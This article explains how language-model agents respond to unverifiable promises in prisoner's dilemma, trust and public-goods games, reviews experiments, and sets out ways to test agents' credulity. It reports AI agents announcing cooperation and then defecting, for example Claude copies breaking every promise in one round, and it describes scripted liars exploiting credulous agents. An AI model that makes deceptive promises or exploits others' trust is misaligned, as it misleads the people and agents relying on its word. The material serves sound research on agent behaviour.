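# Credulity of language-model agents toward unverifiable promises, and how it is exploited

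## What an unverifiable promise is and when believing one makes sense

Credulity toward unverifiable promises is a tendency to act on another party's word when nothing binds that party to keep it and nobody can check it in time. It has become a practical problem for language-model agents, programs that converse, plan and act on someone's behalf, because developers increasingly let them negotiate, trade and divide work with agents that other people run. An agent that believes too readily loses its gains to whoever promises most, but one that believes nobody misses out on what only joint work can produce. Researchers study the problem mainly in small games with fixed payoffs, where they can calculate how much an agent lost by relying on a promise.

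Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, ran one of these games with five copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy held five tokens and could put any number of them into a shared pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the five. Every agent wrote a private plan, announced its contribution to the others, and then made its actual choice. In the opening round of all 20 runs, every agent promised to contribute some tokens and then contributed none, so the average payoff was 5.00 tokens.

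No agent in that round was harmed by another's lie, because none acted on one. If one agent had believed the other four and contributed all five of its tokens, it would have finished with 1.5 tokens and each of the others with 6.5.

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not itself lower the sender's payoff, it binds nobody, and the receiver cannot check it before acting. A promise is cheap talk in which an agent states what it will do next. Credulity means acting on a promise more than the sender's incentives and record justify. Exploitability is how much payoff an agent loses, or its partner gains, when the partner promises cooperation and does not deliver. Credulity and exploitability are both different from cooperativeness. An agent may contribute because it believes the others' promises or because it would have contributed anyway. An agent that believes a false promise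 also loses nothing by believing it if the belief does not change its move.

### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoffs are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

The 0 is the sucker's payoff, which a player gets for cooperating while the other defects. Theorists write the four payoffs as T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (sucker, 0), and the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, also require 2R > T + S, so that two players who meet repeatedly cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. These payoffs meet that condition, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

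In the trust game, a sender starts with some money, say 10 points, and may pass any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver decides how much of the tripled sum to return. If the sender passes everything and the receiver returns half of the 30, both finish with 15. If the receiver instead returns nothing, the sender loses 10 and the receiver gains 30. The relevant promise is the receiver's, made before the sender decides, about how much to return.

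The five copies of Claude played a public-goods game. Each of *n* players holds *e* tokens and contributes *c* of them. The experimenter multiplies the pool by *m* and shares it equally, so a player's payoff is *e* − *c* + (*m*/*n*) × (total contributions). *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) explains that the multiplier must be greater than 1, so that each contributed token makes the group richer, but less than the group size, so that the contributor gets back less than a full token. Each player therefore does best by contributing nothing, even though the group does best when everyone contributes everything. The version worked through below has five players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, which returns 0.32 of each token to its contributor. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested language-model agents in a game with the same endowment and multiplier but four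 players, which raises the return to 0.4.

### Cheap talk

The formal theory of messages that carry no direct penalty or reward goes back to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 article *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender who knows something the receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. There is always an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own) where the message means nothing, which economists call babbling. The receiver ignores all messages, so the sender has no reason to make them informative, and because they are uninformative, the receiver is right to ignore them.

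Whether the sender and receiver can do better than babbling depends on how closely their interests align. Suppose the sender knows a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants its action to match the number, and the sender wants the action to be 0.1 higher. The receiver cannot trust an exact report, because the sender would always add a little, but it can trust a coarse one. Suppose the sender reports only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the receiver responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Senders with lower numbers therefore prefer 0.15, those with higher numbers prefer 0.65, and neither group has a reason to misreport. If the gap between the two preferred actions is smaller, the ranges can be finer. Once the gap reaches 0.25,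 no dividing line works and only babbling remains.

A promise is about what the sender will do next, whereas Crawford and Sobel's messages are about a fact. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's 1996 survey *Cheap Talk* discusses two properties that make a statement of intent credible. The statement is self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the receiver believed it. It is self-signalling if the sender would want the receiver to believe it only when it is true. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once has neither property. The sender does better by defecting against a partner who believes the promise, and a sender who plans to defect wants to be believed just as much as one who plans to cooperate. The receiver's promise in the trust game and the contributor's promise in the public-goods game lack both properties for the same reasons.

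In the weakest-link game that Shi and colleagues ran, a promise does commit its sender. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If the other four put in 5, a player earns 5 by also putting in 5 but only 4 by putting in 4, so a player that lies about its effort hurts itself. Claude Opus 4.6, which had broken every announcement in the opening round of the public-goods game, kept all 1,000 of its announcements here. Even with these shared interests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick broke about 25%.

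*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the temptation to break a promise as the most a player could earn by breaking its announcement, if the others keep theirs, minus what it would earn by keeping it. When everyone promises full cooperation, this is 2 points in the prisoner's dilemma above and zero in the weakest-link game. Across nine models and six games played once, agents broke 56.6% of announcements. This figure is a poor estimate of how often agents break their own promises, because the experimenters assigned the announcements and counted every departure from them, including those that helped the group. In the public-goods game, however, every profitable departure harms the others.

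### When belief pays

The trust game shows most clearly when an agent should act on a promise. Suppose the receiver promises to return half of the tripled sum but returns nothing if it breaks its word. If *p* is the probability that the receiver keeps its word, the sender gets back an average of 1.5*p* points for each point sent, so sending is better than keeping the point when *p* is above 2/3. The threshold falls as the promised share rises. If the receiver promises the whole tripled sum, sending is worthwhile when *p* is above 1/3. If it promises only a third, sending can never be profitable, because the sender at best gets its own points back. A risk-averse sender should require a higher probability than these thresholds.

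A promise should change *p* only to the extent that keepers are more likely than breakers to make it. In a group where half of the receivers are keepers and every keeper promises, the value of a promise depends on how many breakers also promise. If all of them do, a receiver who promises still has a 50% chance of being a keeper, and sending loses money on average. If half of them do, that chance rises to 2/3, the break-even point. If a quarter do, it rises to 80% and sending makes money on average. A credulous sender acts as though few breakers would lie. Calibrated trust means relying on partners about as often as their record and incentives warrant, which in this example requires some knowledge of how often breakers promise.

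In the public-goods game, an agent that relies on promises can survive some lying. The payoffs with five players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6 are as follows, supposing that a player contributes either everything or nothing:

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.0 | – |
| 4 | 25.6 | 45.6 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 39.2 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 32.8 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 26.4 |
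| 0 | – | 20.0 |

If all five promise to contribute and one lies, the liar gets 45.6 and the other four get 25.6 each, still more than the 20 each would have had if nobody had contributed. If two lie, the contributors get only 19.2 each, so trusting the group leaves them worse off than if nobody had contributed. If each of the other four keeps its promise independently with the same probability, a contributor's expected payoff is above 20 when that probability exceeds about 53%.

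However, beating 20 is a weak standard. Whatever the other four players do, a player ends up with 13.6 more tokens by withholding its 20 than by contributing them. A player that cares only about its own total should therefore withhold even when it is certain that every promise is true. Belief matters for a conditional cooperator, a player that prefers contributing to free-riding if it expects the others to contribute. Its choice depends on whether it believes their promises.

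Cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma does not prove that an agent believed its partner's promise to cooperate. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* on average, and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting earns 1 + *p* more, so the more firmly a self-interested player believes the promise, the more it expects to gain by defecting. An agent that cooperates after receiving a promise may prefer mutual cooperation to a larger payoff, or may have a habit of being agreeable. The trust game is a better test of belief because a purely self-interested sender has a reason to send if it believes the promise and a reason to hold back if it does not, although a generous sender may send either way.

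### Repetition

When the same two players meet repeatedly, keeping a promise can be in a player's interest. Let δ be the probability that another round follows, and suppose the partner plays grim trigger: it cooperates until the other player first defects, then defects for good. Cooperating throughout against such a partner earns 3/(1 − δ) in expectation. Defecting at once earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in expectation. Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. The general threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) uses payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, which give a threshold of 0.35. Its games had a continuation probability of 0.8, well above that threshold.

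A high δ does not guarantee cooperation. As Anwar and Georgalos stress, mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, and which equilibrium the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. Talk can influence those expectations. A promise to cooperate can be self-committing when defecting now would lose the sender its partner's later cooperation, and the receiver can compare each promise with the moves that followed earlier ones. The argument weakens when both players know which round is the last. Defection in that round cannot be punished later, so self-interested players defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

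How a player responds to a defection is its strategy's most telling feature. A player using tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Forgiveness means returning to cooperation after a partner's defection. Tit for tat forgives once the partner has cooperated again, and grim trigger never does. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a softer rule, which they call Forgiver: it answers a defection with one defection of its own and then tries cooperation again, whatever the partner did in the meantime. Against a partner that defects in rounds 3 and 4 and otherwise cooperates, the three rules part company in round 5 (C is cooperation, D defection):

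| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| Tit for tat | C | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Forgiver | C | C | C | D | C | C |

Another common rule, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. Forgiving rules lose some payoff each time they give a committed defector another chance, but grim trigger can permanently end cooperation after a single mistake.

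Betrayal here can mean defection by a partner who had promised to cooperate or by one who had simply been cooperating. A broken promise may show an agent that its partner's words are unreliable, which a silent change of behaviour does not.

### Four kinds of signaller

None of these rules takes account of what players say. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, built a model that does. Two players each decide whether to signal an intention to cooperate, see each other's signal, and then play a one-shot game of the prisoner's-dilemma type. The model has four types of player:

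- An unconditional cooperator signals and always cooperates.
- A conditional cooperator signals, and cooperates only if the partner has signalled too.
- An open defector sends no signal and defects.
- A pretender signals and defects.

The conditional cooperator and the pretender also pay a small cost for thinking the matter through. Leaving that cost aside and using the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, the row player earns the following from each encounter:

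| | Unconditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | Open defector | Pretender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Open defector** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Pretender** | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Listening to signals protects the conditional cooperator from open defectors but not from pretenders. A pretender gains 4 points by lying to a conditional cooperator (5 instead of 1) and nothing by lying to anyone else. An unconditional cooperator loses just as much to a pretender, but credulity isn't the cause, since an open defector would have taken the same 5 points. Payoffs alone therefore don't show whether a victim was credulous.

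Song and colleagues then let players copy those who earn more. When anyone could meet anyone and players reliably copied success, cooperation did not last. If thinking did not reduce a player's payoff, pretenders took over. If it reduced the payoff slightly, pretenders died out as well and open defectors took over, probably because pretending lowers a player's payoff for no benefit once nobody is left to deceive. That outcome resembles babbling, since talk has stopped because it no longer influences anyone. Cooperation did survive on a grid where each player met only its four neighbours, which let cooperators cluster together. The model leaves out four of the eight possible combinations of signal and response, and its players do not remember past partners, so it describes dealings between strangers.

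### Promises between people

People cooperate more after cheap talk than self-interest alone would predict. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg's 2006 article *Promises and Partnership* reports an experiment with a game much like the trust game, in which the second mover could send a free-form message before the first mover chose. Chance could wipe out the first mover's payoff, so a first mover who got nothing could not be sure that the partner had cheated. Promises still made first movers more willing to trust and second movers more likely to repay that trust. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt aversion, which is people's dislike of letting down someone they believe is counting on them. This motive is missing from theories based on self-interest, and it gives the receiver of a human promise a reason to believe it that the payoffs do not show.

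Song and colleagues' review of earlier experiments reports that communication raises cooperation between anonymous strangers who meet once, but that the gain tends to be short-lived. It usually persists when the same people play together repeatedly. Anwar and Georgalos cite a study by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in which chatting before a repeated prisoner's dilemma raised cooperation between people by 53 percentage points. They attribute the effect of communication to agreement on a cooperative plan, the personal commitment that a promise creates, and the chance to renegotiate after cooperation breaks down.

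Their own experiment, with 234 participants, tested the question with a machine partner. People who played the repeated game against GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and in 84% after a single conversation before play. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when the partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. A promise to cooperate from one of these participants was therefore good evidence of their next move, in a setting where cooperation could be in a player's interest and the partner usually cooperated first.

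## How to test whether an agent believes a promise

A tester has to infer whether an agent believes a promise from how the agent's moves change when a partner makes one. To attribute the change to the promise, the tester has to keep everything else the same, including the game, the partner's moves and the surrounding text.

### Choosing the game

The prisoner's dilemma is a common choice because it has only two moves and many earlier results to compare with, but an agent can believe a promise and still defect. The trust game largely avoids this problem, and the tester can measure the share of money sent instead of the cooperation rate. A public-goods game shows how an agent responds to several promises at once, but to learn how much each promise matters, the tester must vary the number of players who make one.

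Whichever game the tester picks, the prompt should tell the agent that its own points matter. Otherwise, it is unclear whether an agent that gives its points away has lost anything.

It also helps to include a game in which belief should make no difference. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran four small open-weight models through four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, that use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in different arrangements. In the game called Harmony, cooperating earns a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so a promise gives a self-interested player no reason to change its move. One-sentence messages before each round still raised the rate of cooperation by 18 to 24 percentage points in all four games, including Harmony. Without messages, two of the models had mostly alternated between the two moves, and messages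 largely stopped this. Some of the increase in the prisoner's dilemma therefore probably had nothing to do with believing the partner.

The tester must also decide what to tell the agents about the game's length. Lorè and colleagues had agents play ten rounds without telling them when the game would end. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes an experiment in which some sessions stated a fixed number of rounds and others stated the probability that the game would continue after each round. A known last round makes the final moves hard to interpret, because defecting is then the better move even against an honest partner. Agents that know nothing about the length have to guess, and different models may guess differently. A stated continuation probability avoids both problems. A probability of 0.9 gives ten rounds on average, and the tester can draw the actual lengths once and reuse them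 for every model. A fixed length makes losses easier to calculate, but the tester should then analyze the last round separately.

### Scripting the partner

A scripted opponent follows the same fixed rules for its messages and moves with every model tested. With a live opponent, the agent's first response affects what the opponent does next, so two models can soon face very different behaviour.

A tester who wants to know about one agent should begin with scripted partners, because a result from live play between two models describes the pair. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the layout of the persona, the short description of the character a model should play, and measured how much cooperation changed in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate changed by 27 points on average against four scripted opponents, and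 by 75 points when two copies of the model played each other. Live play also increased the effect in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it in DeepSeek V3.2. Live partners become useful after the scripted tests, because a real deceiver can adapt its promises to the agent it is talking to.

A basic set of scripts has a keeper, which promises to cooperate and does, and a liar, which makes the same promise and defects. The tester should also run both scripts without messages.

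The promises can come from the experimenter or from other agents. If the experimenter writes them, every model reads the same words, and the keeper and the liar differ only in what they do next. But a stock sentence may be less persuasive than a capable agent's promise, which can include reasons, flattery or conditions. Promises written by agents are more realistic but harder to compare. An agent that writes its own promise may also cooperate because of what it wrote rather than what it read. One solution is to collect promises from live games, along with any private plans the agents recorded behind them, and show the same collection to every tested model. If both players write messages during the test, the tester should reveal them together, as Lorè and colleagues did, so that neither player writes in reply to the other.

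### Control conditions

A run without messages is the obvious comparison, but it leaves several explanations open. An agent might cooperate more because it received any message at all, or because the word "cooperate" appeared just before its choice. The following conditions separate these possibilities:

| What the agent reads before moving | What the comparison with an ordinary promise shows |
|---|---|
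| No message | The total effect of the promise |
| An irrelevant sentence, presented as the partner's message | Whether any message would have worked |
| The promise, presented as the agent's own earlier words | Whether it matters who made the promise |
| A statement that the partner will defect | Whether the agent responds to the meaning |
| The promise, from a partner that broke earlier promises | Whether the partner's record matters |

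Lorè and colleagues used versions of the first three. They took recorded games, changed only the current message, and measured how likely the model was to choose each move. Because the models had open weights, they could read these probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers. In another experiment, they combined the partner's last move with a standard message that stressed either mutual benefit or the sender's own interest. The partner's last move changed how the messages affected the steadiness of the agent's choices. A test of belief can use the same design and measure the cooperation rate.

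Replaying recorded games ensures that two conditions have exactly the same history, but that history may include moves the tested agent would never have made.

A partner that broke its promises has also defected, so an agent that stops cooperating with it may be reacting to the defections alone. To find out whether the broken promises matter, the tester needs to compare this partner with one that defected just as often but promised nothing. The history the agent reads must also list earlier promises beside the moves, or the agent may be unable to tell the two partners apart.

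### Three measures

Three differences summarise the results:

- Message effect = cooperation rate after a promise − cooperation rate with no message.
- Discrimination = cooperation rate after a promise from a past keeper − cooperation rate after the same promise from a past breaker.
- Exploitation loss = best achievable payoff against the liar − payoff the agent obtained.

The message effect is easiest to interpret when the partner has no record, as in the opening round. The invented figures below show how five kinds of agent would score, with rates in per cent and differences in percentage points:

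| Agent | No message | Promise, no record | Promise, past keeper | Promise, past breaker | Message effect | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agreeable | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Credulous | 30 | 85 | 90 | 80 | 55 | 10 |
| Calibrated | 30 | 70 | 90 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Looks only at moves | 30 | 30 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Distrustful | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An agent is credulous if it shows both a high message effect and low discrimination, meaning that promises change what it does but evidence about the partner's honesty has little effect. Such an agent relies on promises more than the sender's record justifies. Neither result is enough to show credulity on its own. A high message effect is not a fault in itself, because a stranger's promise can carry real information, and an agent that ignores its partner altogether shows no discrimination.

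This reading assumes that a partner gains by breaking its promise. In the weakest-link game, even a partner with a poor record has a reason to keep its word, so an agent that believes such a partner may be reasoning well about incentives.

### Losses over ten rounds

Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The partner promises to cooperate before every round and always defects. An agent that believes the promise and cooperates in *k* rounds earns 0 in each of those rounds and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 10 − *k*. The partner earns 5*k* + (10 − *k*) = 10 + 4*k*. No strategy can earn more than 1 per round against constant defection, so the best possible total is 10 and the agent's exploitation loss is *k*.

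If an agent stops believing after one lie, it finishes with 9 points and the liar with 14. If it believes every promise, it finishes with 0 and the liar with 50. Each believed lie lowers the agent's score by 1 point and raises the liar's by 4, so their combined score rises by 3. A tester who reports only the two players' average score would record exploitation as an improvement.

An agent that always cooperates also loses all 10 points, so the tester should run the same defector without messages to separate credulity from a habit of cooperating. If an agent cooperates in six rounds against the liar and in two against the silent defector, the promises account for four of its six lost points.

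Not every loss is a mistake, because the partner might have been an honest player that promises to cooperate and follows tit for tat. An agent that also plays tit for tat earns 30 against an honest partner and 9 against the liar, while an agent that always defects earns 14 and 10. If *q* is the probability that the partner is honest, tit for tat earns more on average when 30*q* + 9(1 − *q*) is greater than 14*q* + 10(1 − *q*), which is true when *q* is above 1/17, or about 6%. In a game of this length, it is usually worth risking one point to find out whether a partner is honest, but losing a second point to the same liar is harder to justify.

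The formula is also less informative when the liar starts out by cooperating. Suppose the partner cooperates for five rounds whatever the agent does, then defects for five. An agent that defects throughout earns 30 points, while one that cooperates for the first six rounds and then defects earns 19. Only one point of that 11-point loss comes from a broken promise. The other ten come from not exploiting the partner while it cooperated. For this kind of script, the tester should count losses only from the first broken promise onward.

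Losses from different studies also need a common scale. In the game that Anwar and Georgalos used, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, an agent that believes one lie loses 17 points and the liar gains 20. Dividing the agent's total loss by the loss from one believed lie converts the total to a number of rounds.

### Other measures of trust

Asking an agent whether it trusts its partner is quicker than having it play games. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers match the agent's behavior. They paired GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 each with a copy of itself and tried to build trust through friendly conversation, prewritten dialogues or instructions describing an established relationship. Each model then answered an 18-question trust questionnaire from psychology, played 36 versions of an investment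 game, and faced attempts to change its answers to disputed questions. The persuasive message for each question was always the same, so only the relationship established beforehand could make it more effective.

All the methods of building trust made persuasion more successful, but their effects on the other measures differed. Friendly conversation greatly raised GPT-4o's reported faith in its partner but hardly changed its investments. DeepSeek-V3 invested less after trust-building when the sums were large. Across the methods, scores on similar tests rose and fell together, but the correlations between questionnaires, investments and persuasion ranged from low to strongly negative.

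These correlations concern the effects of trust-building, so they do not show that the most trusting model on one test is the least trusting on another. Some models also invested most of their budget before any trust-building, so they had little room to invest more, which may have weakened the correlations. Even so, a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing a decision. The investment game is the closest of the three measures to a test of promises, if the tester adds a promise about how much the receiver will return.

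A model's predictions about behaviour can also differ from how it behaves. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2 27B how traits such as age and openness would affect the amount a person sends in the trust game. The models then played as 50 people with different traits. The researchers compared the predicted and actual rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. The median correlation ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the question.

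In a repeated version, the models forecast their own transfers to scripted receivers that returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5. Mannekote and colleagues measured consistency by the average absolute difference between forecast and actual transfers across rounds. The error mostly grew as the models forecast further ahead.

A test of promises can make a similar comparison by asking the agent how likely its partner is to keep its word. If the receiver promises to return half of the tripled sum, the sender breaks even on average when the chance of the promise being kept is 2/3. An agent that puts the chance at 40% and still sends everything is either being generous or not acting on its stated belief. Testers should put the question to a separate copy of the agent, because answering it may change the next move. When Mannekote and colleagues showed the models their own predictions before play, the correlation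 rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 in the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero in Gemma. Testers can also let an agent pay to verify a claim and look for distrust in what it spends.

Belief shift measures a message's effect more directly. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied it in Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden wolves through discussion. They collected 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. For each message, a model in the position of a villager rated both players from −3 (certainly a villager) to +3 (certainly a wolf), read the message, and then reported on another seven-point scale how far its view had moved.

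When the 40 tested model configurations already trusted an accuser, their suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf. When they distrusted a wolf that made an accusation, suspicion rose by only 0.14. In that case, suspicion fell by 0.12 among models with at least 30 billion parameters and rose by 0.30 among those with 4 billion or fewer. The larger models therefore distinguished better between speakers they trusted and distrusted, but this did not protect them from wolves they trusted.

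An accusation is a claim about a hidden fact, not a promise, and a belief shift doesn't show whether the agent would lose anything. Yang and colleagues also reminded each model of its earlier rating before asking about the shift, which may have anchored its answer. A tester can avoid this by asking some copies of the agent before the promise and others after it, then comparing the two groups' average answers.

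### How many runs a test needs

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so one game is weak evidence of how an agent usually behaves. Suppose each run yields one decision and the agent cooperates about half the time. With *n* runs in each condition, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two cooperation rates is about 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*). This is 25 percentage points with 30 runs per condition, 14 with 100 and 7 with 400. Comparing two models' discrimination involves four cooperation rates, so with 100 runs per condition the margin rises to about 20 points.

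Ten rounds of one game are not ten independent observations, because each move affects the next. Lorè and colleagues generated 100 pairs of agents per condition and estimated uncertainty by resampling whole pairs. Ye and colleagues used 30 runs per condition, which was enough to detect their 75-point effect, though the confidence interval was still wide, from 62 to 88 points. A 14-point difference in Gemini 2.5 Flash was not statistically significant, and 30 runs per condition are too few to reliably distinguish a moderate message effect from none.

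More runs don't help if they are nearly identical. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is, and when it is low, a hundred runs may all give the same answer. The tester then needs to vary the wording, the names and the order of the options. Testing many combinations makes it more likely that some results will look significant by chance. Lorè and colleagues made 96 comparisons. If messages had no effect, about five of these would still look significant at the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers applied a statistical correction.

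Averages can also hide a pattern within a run. In the same study, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its move at every opportunity in 91.5% of its games without messages. An agent that does this has a cooperation rate of 50% and seems to withdraw its trust in one round and restore it in the next, even if it ignores its partner. Researchers can detect this by reading the individual sequences of moves or by pairing the agent with a partner that never changes its behaviour.

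The test also needs a rule for unreadable answers. Ye and colleagues counted an answer as defection if it was still unreadable after one retry, which can make a model that ignores the answer format look distrustful. Lorè and colleagues excluded the affected pairs, 0.2% of the total, and found that including the usable data from them did not change which effects were significant.

### Wording, personas and memory

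The study by Ye and colleagues shows how strongly apparently minor choices can affect a result. They varied the layout of the persona, the wording of the game and the presentation of past rounds, and tested four models in play against copies of themselves. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation rate that each kind of change produced, in percentage points:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
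|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Game wording | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Memory format | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The model's persona instructions were to maximise its long-term payoff and look for patterns it could exploit. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when these instructions were a short paragraph and in 23.0% when they were a bulleted list. Only the paragraph called the model "a strategic participant", so some of the difference may come from the wording rather than the layout. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports overlapping results and is not independent confirmation. It also reports that against an opponent that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round when the persona was a table than when it was a paragraph. Cooperating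 earns 3 points against such an opponent and defecting earns 5, so the format must have turned almost constant cooperation into almost constant defection.

If an agent already cooperates almost all the time, finding that a promise has almost no effect on its cooperation doesn't show whether it believes the promise. None of these games included promises, but with the paragraph, a promise could have raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 1.8 points, and a tester might have concluded that promises do not affect it. With the list, the same promise could have raised cooperation by as much as 77 points.

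With this kind of error, the message effect or discrimination score changes substantially when the tester rewrites the prompt without changing its meaning. To catch it, the tester should repeat the promise and no-message conditions under several personas, wordings and history formats, and report the range of results as well as the average. If the deployed agent will have a particular system prompt, the test should include it.

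Changing the size of the payoffs can serve as a further check. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the experimenters multiplied every payoff by the same number and ran the game in both English and Vietnamese. Neither change alters which move earns more. Larger stakes may still change how a cautious agent behaves. In a study with budgets from $10 to $100,000, Buyl and colleagues found that one model's average investment score fell from 58% to 33% as the stakes rose from low to high. Testers comparing models should therefore use the same stakes for all of them.

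### Recognition of a famous game

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma and similar experiments. A model that recognises one may give the textbook answer, or the answer it thinks the experimenter wants, instead of responding to its partner. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) reports a test in which six recent models were given the instructions from published simulations and asked to infer the purpose. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases. The rate was higher for experiments on cooperation and trust, at 77.1% of judgments, and for public-goods games, at 91.2%. These results do not prove that recognition changed the models' behaviour, but they make it hard to rule out that a model is giving a textbook answer.

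The simplest way to make the game harder for a model to recognise is to hide its name. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never named the game or mentioned prisoners to the models, and called the two moves blue and yellow. A model may prefer one colour or the option it reads first, so the tester should swap the labels in half the runs. The model can still recognise the game from its payoffs. To check for this, the tester can ask a separate copy of the model what the experiment is about. Comparing results from the disguised and named games then shows whether recognition changes the effect of the message.

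A more demanding control keeps the prisoner's dilemma story but changes the payoffs so that cooperating is better for the agent whatever its partner does. If the agent still defects, it is probably repeating what it learned about the standard game. If it cooperates in the new game but responds to promises in the old one, its behaviour is less likely to come from recognising the prisoner's dilemma.

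## How far promises change what agents do in trust and public-goods games

How much a promise can raise an agent's cooperation depends on how much the agent already cooperates without communication. In the trust game, many models already send a good deal. In the 2024 paper *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Chengxing Xie, Canyu Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 and several older models play the sender, with $10 to divide and a variety of invented personas. The models generally sent money, and GPT-4's behaviour was the closest to that of people.

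Some of the money an agent sends in a trust game is probably a gift. Xie and colleagues also ran a dictator game, in which the receiver cannot return anything. GPT-4 sent more in the trust game than in the dictator game, so it seems to have counted on some return. Suppose an agent with $10 sends $6 in the dictator game and $7 in the trust game. Generosity can account for the $6 and the expected return for about $1, and a promise could add at most the remaining $3. A tester who saw only the $7 would overestimate how much the agent trusted its partner.

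### Short messages between two players

Lorè and colleagues ran an experiment large enough to show how much the effect of messages differs between models. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters played in six settings, such as business, friendship and diplomacy, for a total of 19,200 pairs. The experiment mainly measured how often an agent changed its move from one round to the next, which messages cut from 63.8% to 18.9%.

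In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated in 42% of rounds without messages and in 72% with them. Cooperating also became safer, as the share of cooperative moves met with defection fell from 28% without messages to 12% with them.

The prompt told agents not to reveal their planned moves, so an agent could appeal to mutual benefit but was not supposed to promise to cooperate. The prompt also warned that messages were not binding and that the partner would use them to raise its own score. Cooperation rose despite the warning, and an explicit promise might have raised it further.

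The averages combine two very different kinds of model. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent for the prisoner's dilemma, and the change in percentage points for both that game and Harmony, where cooperating pays more whatever the partner does:

| | Prisoner's dilemma, no message | Prisoner's dilemma, message | Change | Change in Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.7 | 90.5 | +46.8 | +44.3 |
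| Granite 3.3 8B | 48.3 | 75.6 | +27.3 | +31.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.8 | 82.3 | +10.5 | +0.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 79.8 | +9.3 | +0.7 |

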